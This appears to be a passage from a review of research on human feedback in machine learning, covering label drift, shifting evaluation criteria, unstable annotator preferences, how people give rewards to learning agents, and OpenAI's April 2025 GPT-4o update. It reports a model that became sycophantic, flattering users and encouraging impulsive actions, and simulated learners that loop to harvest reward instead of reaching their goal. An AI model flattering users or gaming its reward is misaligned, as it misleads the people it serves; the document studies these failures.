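But slips of this kind should move about as many pages into the category as out of it, and for six of the nine experts the changes were significantly lopsided. Amershi's slides cite a chi-square test of symmetry, which compares how many items moved in each direction. Suppose an expert changed 37 labels. Dropping 20 pages from the category and adding 17 could easily be chance. But if she dropped 30 and added 7, her category has almost certainly become narrower, because the test statistic is (30 − 7)²/37, or 14.3, and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20.

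A lopsided change doesn't show that the later labels are better. Four weeks is long enough to forget one's earlier standard, so some of the experts may have adopted a new one that was no better. The other three experts may also have changed their standards without the test detecting it. Someone who stopped accepting timetables and started accepting restaurant reviews, in equal numbers, would have a new standard, but the changes would look like random slips.

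### Group first, decide later

Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people group items they are unsure how to label. In the example from Amershi's talk, someone is sorting pages into "cat" and "not cat". Ordinary labelling software would make her decide at once whether a page about lions counts. With structured labelling, she can create a group within either category, tag it "lions", and add similar pages as she finds them. If she later changes her mind about lions, she can move the whole group. She can also use the tags to recall her earlier decisions. An assisted version recommends groups and shows similar pages to help with each decision.

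Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study. According to Amershi, people who used structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to the traditional method. The extra revisions are a good sign because people were correcting labels they no longer agreed with.

Part of the gain in consistency is automatic, since every page in a group gets the same label. If the labeller makes a bad decision about pages on lions, she will apply it to all of them. Structured labelling also takes more effort than pressing one of two buttons, and the extra effort is wasted on a category that has few doubtful cases.

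Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, adapted the idea for crowd workers. Someone who hires a crowd normally has to write guidelines first, which means predicting the doubtful cases before seeing them. Revolt uses the workers' disagreements to find those cases. Several workers first vote on each item independently, and only the items they disagree on need more work. For those, each worker writes a short explanation of their vote, reads the others' and sorts the item into a named category, such as "cartoon cats". The person who commissioned the labels then chooses a label for each category.

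Chang and colleagues found that Revolt produced high-quality labels without any guidelines, but at a higher cost than ordinary crowdsourcing. The categories can recover some of that cost later, because another team that wants cartoon cats included, or the first team if it changes its mind, can redraw the boundary without paying for new labels. Versions in which workers saw each other's explanations were more accurate and cheaper than versions in which they worked alone.

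However, Revolt relies on disagreement between workers to find doubtful cases. If every worker assumes that lions don't count, nobody will ask the person in charge, who may have wanted them included. A project can reduce this risk by paying workers to look for cases the guidelines leave open before labelling starts, then adding rulings on a few of them as examples.

Both methods save the reason for a decision along with the decision, while a typical preference comparison saves only the choice. Suppose a developer decides halfway through a project that annotators have been giving too much credit for friendly openings. She can rewrite the guidelines for the next batch, but the earlier comparisons aren't grouped by "friendly opening", so she can't revise them together. She would have to find the affected comparisons some other way or collect them again.

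### Criteria that change during grading

Developers who build products on language models often use automatic tests to check the outputs. Some tests are ordinary code, and others use a second language model to judge the outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help people write these tests. A language model suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and drafts several tests for each. Meanwhile, the developer grades sample outputs with a thumb up or down, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match her grades. This works well only if her standard stays the same while she grades.

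Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The researchers provided a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other named things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without listing hashtags. That model is long out of date, but this section is about changes in the practitioners' standards.

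Five of the nine participants wanted to add new criteria when they met new kinds of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke it, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes dropped the hash sign and listed "Nike" instead of "#Nike", and had to work out whether the rule against hashtags covered that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

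Shankar and colleagues use the term criteria drift for the way people's criteria change as they grade outputs. They describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. The two participants who graded between five and ten outputs before choosing any criteria found it useful, but people who started this way still refined their criteria later. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades.

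One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This person would look reliable on a repeat test. High consistency within a session can therefore hide a change in someone's standard, especially if they remember their earlier grades and feel bound by them.

Some of the uncertainty arose because a thumbs-up was supposed to mean that the output passed every criterion, and three participants found it hard to keep them all in mind. Someone who forgets the word limit on one output and remembers it on the next will grade inconsistently even if her criteria never change.

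The two participants may have relaxed the proper-noun rule because they saw from real outputs that it was too strict, in which case the change was an improvement. Or they may have become used to a mistake that the model kept making, in which case they might have kept the strict rule if they had started with a better model. The music students who used Wekinator similarly changed their goals to suit what their instruments could learn. If graders adapt to the model they are grading, the same person may grade an old model and a new one by different standards.

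Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would stabilize with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to the way courts refine legal standards case by case. They may be right, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to show it. Criteria could change a lot over the first 50 outputs and hardly at all after that.

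EvalGen's users were changing their own criteria, so they were more like people who write rubrics than hired annotators. A rubric written before anyone has read many responses will probably need revision. Annotators who follow someone else's guidelines may similarly reinterpret them as they work, but the study didn't test this.

### Showing people the doubtful cases early

If people refine a category by meeting hard cases, it makes sense to show them those cases early. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built a system that does this for images. They first interviewed five experts in content moderation, the job of deciding what a platform should allow, and studied 20 definitions that such experts use at work. Moderators typically set a rough scope, then search for borderline images, which they said were hard to find, and refine the definition.

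The system follows the same two stages. For "healthy food", a language model first proposes narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and finds pictures of each. The user decides which belong, which do not and which to discard. The system then shows her small batches of images that are borderline for the same reason, such as salads with a creamy dressing. She labels them and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle is fine. A language model drafts several new versions of the definition, and the system keeps the one that best matches all her labels so far. A second model, which can read images and text, uses this definition as its instructions for classifying new images.

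Wang and colleagues pick these images by asking a language model to look for cases that the wording of the definition leaves open. They don't use ordinary active learning because the images a model is unsure about may not match the ones people find ambiguous. Their approach should work better for finding out what someone thinks, as opposed to where the classifier needs more training.

However, a weakness of the rule for choosing the next definition is that it gives labels from the first round as much weight as labels from the last. If a user accepted creamy salads early on and then changed her mind, her old labels will shift the definition back toward her earlier standard unless she corrects them.

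Nine people with no professional moderation experience each used the system in a 90-minute session. In another session, they used a manual alternative, searching for borderline images themselves and editing the definition by hand. They worked on "healthy food" in one session and "paid to play" in the other, a real moderation category for images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. At the end of each session they labelled 200 new images, and Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the classifier's. The table gives average F-scores.

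| Category and method | Model given only the short description | Definition expanded automatically | Definition after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

In three of the four rows, people's input improved the classifier more than automatic expansion did. The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weaker. On "paid to play", Agile Deliberation gained 11 points over the short description and the manual method gained 8. The nine sessions on that category had to cover both methods, so each average comes from only a few people, and the 3-point gap could easily be chance. On "healthy food", the manual group started at 0.82 and had little room to improve.

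That starting score is odd, because both groups had the same category. People who had used Agile Deliberation agreed with only a third of the images that the model with the short description called healthy (a precision of 0.33), while people who had used the manual method agreed with nearly three-quarters (0.73). Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between participants, which is plausible in such small groups. But the participants labelled the test images after their sessions, so an hour of judging borderline cases, such as creamy salads and smoothies, may have made some of them stricter. "Paid to play" shows no similar gap, which counts against a change in standards but doesn't rule it out. Testing this would require people to label the same images before and after the session.

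The participants found the system easier to use than the manual method, and all nine preferred it. They rated the effort needed to do well at 3.11 with the system and 4.67 with the manual method, on a survey scale where lower was better. In the manual sessions, they tried about seven searches on average and often kept returning to one kind of doubtful case. One explained, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." The people who taught robots without advice had the same trouble with near misses.

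Wang and colleagues didn't let anyone work on the same category twice, because they expected people to have a clear boundary after the first session. Shankar and colleagues expected criteria to keep changing. Neither team brought people back later to check.

### When there may be no preference to find

The people in the studies so far had an idea of what they wanted, even if it was vague or changing. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators have no preference about what they are judging, and that developers train models on their answers anyway.

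Their argument draws on two older lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions on different occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate".

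Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments of language model responses are not like this. When one response is clearly better, most annotators probably do prefer it. They worry more about questions of harm, politics and appropriateness.

To look for unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues needed datasets in which the same person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. Few exist, but they found two. PRISM contains people's scores for language model responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various requests are. The researchers used a language model to represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how close the lists were on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They treated two prompts as similar at 0.9 or above in PRISM and at 0.7 or above in PluriHarms. They counted a similar pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's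 scores for it differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. These percentages are hard to interpret because Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points as roughly one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. If such changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation, whatever the size of the typical change. The threshold is therefore more informative than the share of pairs above it, since it shows that changes of around 15 points are ordinary.

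The other reason applies to PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, while in each of the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful. A careful annotator should give the two prompts in those four pairs different scores, so the three equivalent pairs are a fairer test of consistency. On these, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

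Some annotators in PRISM scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 repeats with a gap of at least 15 points and classified them by hand. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or carelessness, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

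These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they include only people who had changed their scores. The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude mainly when they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another, as with a greeting, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases with generic content fell into that group. Someone who moved the slider carelessly would leave the same record as someone with no preference, and someone who saw the greeting next to a warmer one might have had a good reason to score it lower that time.

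In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because less consistent annotators also tend to judge more permissively.

The scale may explain part of this. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has almost no room to disagree with herself by 15 points, so she will look consistent whether or not she thinks carefully. Filtering for consistency would therefore favour people who find everything harmful. Some verdicts would also change if developers removed the same number of annotators at random, particularly where the vote was close. The 18.6% figure is evidence that filtering has large effects, but not that the filtered verdicts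 are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss other explanations for the inconsistency, including inattention. They point out that it remained among annotators who had passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varied with the wording and the type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though it could still explain some items, because someone can read an attention check closely and then hurry through a greeting. The researchers also accept that the problem may be less common in other datasets and may have little effect on the finished models.

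### Which old labels to keep

When someone gives the same item two different labels, the right response depends on why she did it. She may have learned something, in which case the later label is better. She may be wavering between two defensible answers, so neither label is better. Or she may not have been paying attention.

| Cause | What repeated labels should show | What to do with the earlier labels |
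|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changes concentrated in one kind of item, often in one direction | Revise those that the new standard affects |
| Wavering | Changes in both directions, mostly on close cases | Keep both labels as evidence of a weak preference |
| Inattention | Changes on easy items as well as hard ones | Replace them, or collect more labels and take the majority |

A third round of labels would help separate these causes. If someone learned between the first two rounds and then settled, her third set of labels should match the second much better than it matches the first. If she is wavering or making random slips, any two rounds should agree about equally. Researchers could also show her both of her labels for an item and ask which she stands by. Someone who slipped will usually see it at once, and someone who has learned should be able to give a reason that also covers similar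 items. These checks still don't prove that the new standard is better, as the relaxed proper-noun rule shows. Researchers would need a right answer or a good argument to prove that.

A majority vote corrects slips well. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, as in the simple model of the web page experiment, the majority of three independent labels is wrong only about 3% of the time. But majority voting does harm when someone's standard has changed because she has learned, since two labels from before the change will outvote the one that reflects what she now thinks.

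Voting also loses information when an annotator wavers. If she would choose response A three times out of four, a majority vote records only that A won, while keeping all her choices shows how weak her preference is. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such choices can be useful for training, but warn that a formula like Bradley-Terry can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from one that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses.

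Most preference datasets can't support any of these checks, because the same person rarely judges the same responses twice. Developers could add a small number of repeats. Suppose an annotator judges 200 comparisons twice and changes her mind on 36. Comparisons have no "in" and "out" labels, so the developer has to choose a feature to track, such as length. If 24 of the changes switch to the shorter response and 12 to the longer one, the test of symmetry gives a value of 4.0, just enough to suggest that her standard has moved. The repeats should come late enough that she has forgotten her first answers, or she may repeat a judgment she no longer believes, as one EvalGen user did.

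## What do people mean when they reward or correct a learner?

A learner can misinterpret feedback even from a labeller whose standard never changes. Rewards are especially easy to misread because the same number can mean many things. Similarly, an owner who says "good boy" to her dog may be praising what it just did, encouraging it to continue, or expressing relief that it has stopped chewing the sofa.

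Reinforcement learning algorithms use rewards more narrowly. They credit a reward to the learner's last action, or to the situation that action led to, and search for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Several research teams have let people give the rewards by hand, so that someone who can't program could still train a robot or a game character. This works only if people give rewards the way the algorithm assumes.

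### Rewarding an empty bowl

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption with a video game in which 18 people taught a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players dragged the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to make the reward about that object, but they couldn't tell the robot what to do. The instructions described all of these messages as feedback.

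Many players used rewards for objects to suggest the next step. The clearest case is a reward for an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf in front of the robot. Leaving it there does not help to bake a cake, so the player was presumably asking the robot to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. For eight players, fewer than half of all their rewards for objects were for the object the robot had just used.

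The algorithm ignored which object the player had clicked and credited the reward to the robot's last action. If the robot had just put down the spoon and the player rewarded the bowl to mean "use this next", the algorithm made the robot more likely to put down the spoon again. Many players noticed that clicking on objects made no difference and stopped doing it, so the researchers recorded less of what people wanted to express as training went on.

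In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed the robot so that people could also guide its next action. In a second user study, it learned significantly better on several measures. When people have a choice, they also seem to want to give more than rewards. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could teach a simulated drone by demonstration, by feedback or by giving examples of a concept. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and most used it only after trying another method.

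The players in the kitchen also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. The robot's improvement doesn't fully explain this, because most players were already giving more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when it was still making many mistakes. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped punishing it because it showed no immediate reaction.

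Later experiments support both. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out once players could direct a reward at the robot itself, so some of the earlier praise was probably encouragement. In another version, the robot could undo an action the player disliked. Players then felt less ignored, and the robot learned faster.

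Despite these misunderstandings, 17 of the 18 players taught the original robot the recipe. This may be partly because the algorithm gave little weight to rewards in the distant future.

### When praise keeps a learner from its goal

A reinforcement learner usually gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A learner with a discount factor of 0 counts only the next reward.

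Suppose a learner is three steps from its goal, and reaching the goal ends the session. Its teacher gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

If the learner steps forward and back forever, each pair of steps is worth 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. Each pair also counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before, so the total is

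0.55 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.55 / 0.19 ≈ 2.89

The learner therefore collects more reward by never reaching the goal. Each of the teacher's rewards was reasonable, since she praised every step towards the goal and punished every step away from it. But her punishments were too small to cancel the praise the learner earned by repeating the steps forward.

A prize at the goal can fix this, but it may have to be large. One step from the goal, the learner can either take the prize or keep stepping back and forward. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forward is worth (0.9 − 0.5)/0.19, or about 2.1 times the reward for an ordinary step, so the prize has to be larger than that. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to be about 25 times the reward for an ordinary step.

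Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. They looked at 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, one with Tetris and one with a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines in a game.

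Knox and Stone modeled how each of the 19 car trainers gave rewards, then used the models to train new agents to collect as much predicted reward as possible. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. Agents that failed to reach the goal generally collected more predicted reward than those that reached it.

However, these trainers had worked with a short-sighted agent and might have given different rewards to one that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. The researchers randomly assigned each person's robot a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose, and the difference in success between discount factors of 0 and 1 was statistically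 significant (p = 0.0006).

At 0.99 and 1, most trainers adapted by punishing more than they rewarded, and one person with a 0.9 robot complained that only the punishment key worked. But in 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's rewards still contained at least one loop that the robot could repeat for a net gain. Half of the trainers who mostly punished also left such a loop, so generosity can't be the only cause. Rewarding individual steps is risky in itself, because a learner can repeat a step many times but can reach the goal only once.

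The simplest fix is to set the discount factor to 0, so that the learner considers only immediate reward. The learner in the example then compares +1 for stepping forward with −0.5 for stepping back, and walks to the goal. But it learns only which action the teacher approves of in each place, so she has to teach it every step, and it never learns their purpose.

Knox and Stone measured this drawback using a version of the maze in which reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, where it could earn more rewards. This change removes the reason for avoiding the goal. In the three-step example, a learner that repeatedly walks to the goal and restarts gets +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. Robots with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 learned this version about equally well. The researchers then blocked the usual route. Of the successfully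 trained robots, 9 of 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7.

Looking ahead therefore helped the robots learn the goal as well as the route, although fewer than half passed the test even at 0.99. The maze also had only 30 positions, so the algorithm could update its estimate for all of them many times a second. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mainly updated positions near the robot, as a larger task would require, the robots did worse. The researchers suspect praise made familiar places look better than places the robot had never visited.

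### Better than last time

Teachers also judge an action by what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50. The positive labels included praise and treats.

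The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two runs, a "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step.

| The dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
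| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the detour if the dog had previously behaved badly and to punish it otherwise. An algorithm that assumes a given action always deserves the same reward would treat this variation as noise, but it makes sense as a comment on progress, because the same detour was an improvement for a dog that had behaved badly and a lapse for one that had behaved well.

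MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action − value of the learner's usual behaviour

This explains why good trainers can reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, when the learner can do better. It also explains why they can stop rewarding an action once the learner does it reliably, since an action the learner always takes has zero advantage.

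The "alright" dog fits this pattern less well. It behaved in the third run as it had in the first two, so the advantage of its first step was about zero, yet it received the lowest average rating. That rating was clearly below zero, though not significantly different from the "good" dog's. People seem to have compared the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past behaviour. The researchers had also told participants whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the description may have shaped expectations as much as the behaviour did.

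A learner that ignores these expectations can misread praise as criticism. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot and TAMER, an algorithm that predicts how much reward each action will get. They used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for this, it drove forward.

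The problem was that TAMER treated the reward as a measurement. Suppose its estimates are 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that estimate, possibly below the 3 for moving. The researchers' own algorithm, COACH, avoids this by making an action more likely after any positive reward. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used rewards exactly as the algorithm was designed for.

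### Incentive or message?

The loops and the changing ratings make more sense if a reward is a message about what the teacher wants than if it is something the learner is supposed to collect. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) investigated which of the two people intend when they give rewards.

They give the example of Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path to the house and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits as a sign that he is going the right way, he will reach the house, but if he just wants biscuits, he can walk back down the path and earn them again. An owner who thinks of biscuits as incentives should notice this and change her approach, for example by rewarding him only once he is inside, while an owner who thinks of them as messages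 may see no reason to change.

One kind of learner adds a biscuit to the expected payoff of the step. The other compares how likely the owner would be to give a biscuit if the step were right with how likely if it were wrong. Suppose Fido starts out undecided, and his owner rewards right steps 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. After one biscuit, the probability that the step is right is 0.9. After a second biscuit for the same step, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Further biscuits only make Fido more certain that the step is right, so he has no reason to keep repeating it to collect them.

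In three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs, some of which actually learned from the feedback in one of these two ways. People strongly tended to use rewards and punishments as messages. This supports the idea that the loops are not due to generosity alone, and it fits the maze trainers who mostly punished their robots but still left loops.

### Reading too much into a teacher

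People don't always intend to teach, so it may not be best to build learners that always look for the teacher's intention. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that knows it is allowed on the pavement and has to work out, by watching someone walk somewhere, whether it is also allowed on the grass.

A "literal" person walks to her destination without trying to teach anything. If the grass is allowed, she is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement. A "pedagogic" person wants to show the robot the rule, so if the grass is allowed, she deliberately walks on it. If the robot sees someone use the pavement, assumes she is literal, and started with even odds, it should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at two-thirds. If it assumes she is teaching, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. That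 certainty is unjustified if she was only walking home.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. The argument compares how well different pairs do:

literal robot with pedagogic person ≥ literal robot with literal person ≥ pedagogic robot with literal person

The first step assumes that someone who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't try. The second step holds because the literal robot is defined as the best match for a literal person.

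Milli and Dragan then tested the idea on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. A simulated robot had to infer from the moves which colours were safe. The literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group was not significant. One reason is that 30% of those people behaved more like the model of someone just doing the task. Milli and Dragan calculate that this explains only part of the pedagogic robot's poor performance, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

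The experiment used demonstrations, and its conclusion doesn't transfer easily to rewards. The proof requires that teaching never makes things worse for a literal robot. A literal robot tries to collect as many rewards as possible, so a teacher who uses rewards as messages can lead it to repeat the same loop to collect more. This means that taking rewards at face value is not a safe default. As with demonstrations, though, a learner can also go wrong by finding a lesson in something its user did for another reason.

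### What does a thumbs-up mean?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to send an angry letter to her landlord. It replies that she has every right to be furious, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Like a stored preference comparison, the click doesn't show her reasons. She may think the advice is sound, or she may be grateful for the support. She also hasn't sent the letter yet, so the click can't reflect how the landlord will respond.

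Some findings about robots and virtual dogs apply to such ratings better than others. Generosity alone should do little harm, because if users gave every response the same extra credit, the best response would still score highest. The robot in the maze went in loops because it could collect more rewards by taking more steps. Ratings of single responses don't create that opportunity, although a system trained to maximise the total thumbs-up in a conversation might learn to prolong it.

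The more relevant danger is that some kinds of response get extra reward for reasons other than quality. Players who praised the robot to encourage it were using the reward in a way the algorithm wasn't designed for, and so is a user who clicks to show that she feels understood. If agreeable answers get more of these clicks, training will make the model more agreeable. This is one way models can learn sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They can also learn it from preference comparisons.

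Expectations probably matter as well. A user who is used to a curt chatbot may reward a warmer one for the change, just as people rewarded the "bad" dog for taking a detour, and then reward it less often once she is used to it. Asking her to compare two responses reduces this problem, because her expectations apply to both. But if one response guesses the right answer and the other reasons well until it makes a mistake in the last line, her choice doesn't show whether she was asked to judge the answer or the reasoning, or which she actually judged.

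### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on user ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

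OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

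| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI states this as fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal | OpenAI's belief, from what it calls an early assessment |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards sycophancy | OpenAI considers this likely, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers |
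| Users clicked thumbs-up because an answer flattered or agreed with them | Inference; OpenAI's account gives no evidence about users' reasons |
| The model would not have become sycophantic without the new signal | Unknown; OpenAI's account describes no comparison with a model trained without it |

The episode therefore fits the idea that, in training the model, OpenAI misread what users meant, but doesn't prove it. Users may have meant that they liked the answer, as OpenAI assumed, and OpenAI may have given that too much weight. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

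OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The short-sighted robots also learned to do whatever earned approval at each step, but the parallel is only an analogy. The maze robots went wrong when they looked too far ahead, and making them short-sighted fixed this. Their trainers could see whether each step led towards the water, but someone who asks for advice often can't see where it leads until much later.

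OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But these user tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreeable answers, a model trained partly on their ratings should do well in such tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

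OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and count long-term satisfaction more heavily when it uses feedback. The last change should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but it will help less when they never learn that the advice was bad or when they keep enjoying the flattery.

A developer could get more direct evidence by asking a random sample of users a question after they click, for example whether the answer was correct, useful or just nice to read. Some of them could be asked again a week later. This would roughly match the separate channels that Thomaz and Breazeal gave their players. The developer could then train two copies of a model, identical except that only one uses the thumbs signal, and compare how often each agrees with users who are wrong.

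## How much does the form of the question change the answer?

Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up might, if the screen let her, say that it was pleasant to read but probably wrong. The developer would then learn something different, even though her opinion hadn't changed. Shi complains that alignment research often treats the design of such screens as an implementation detail. Researchers in interactive machine learning have instead tested it, by changing part of a screen and measuring the models people then train.

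### What the screen shows

Several of these tests used CueFlik, a program that re-ranks the results of an image search by how they look. A search for "stereo" returns product photos mixed with many other pictures. The user picks a few images that she wants and a few that she doesn't, and CueFlik gives every other image a score:

score = 1 − d₊ / (d₊ + d₋)

Here d₊ is the distance to the nearest wanted example and d₋ the distance to the nearest unwanted one. An image at distance 1 from a wanted example and 3 from an unwanted one scores 0.75. CueFlik also learns from the examples how to measure distance. If the wanted images are all yellow and have nothing else in common, it gives most weight to colour. A few odd examples can therefore distort the whole ranking.

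In *CueFlik*, Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) asked 12 people to train rules for categories such as "product photo". Some versions of the program showed all of the roughly 1,000 search results in their current order, while others showed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches. Each participant had a sheet of ten target images, which the program hid from the results, and the researchers measured how far these images rose in the ranking.

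People who saw only the best and worst matches trained better rules, with fewer examples and in less time. The reported F values correspond to a partial eta squared (the share of the remaining variation that the display accounts for) of 0.32 for quality, 0.44 for the number of examples and 0.39 for time. These effects are large, but a study of 12 people can't estimate their size precisely, and the result for quality was barely significant (p = 0.044).

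Fogarty and colleagues suspect that people who could scroll through the whole ranking noticed small mistakes in the middle and kept adding examples to fix them. Images end up in the middle because they are hard to classify, so using them as examples may have taught CueFlik to rely on irrelevant features. Some versions also showed images that an active learning algorithm had picked as especially informative, but these made no significant difference to the quality of the rules.

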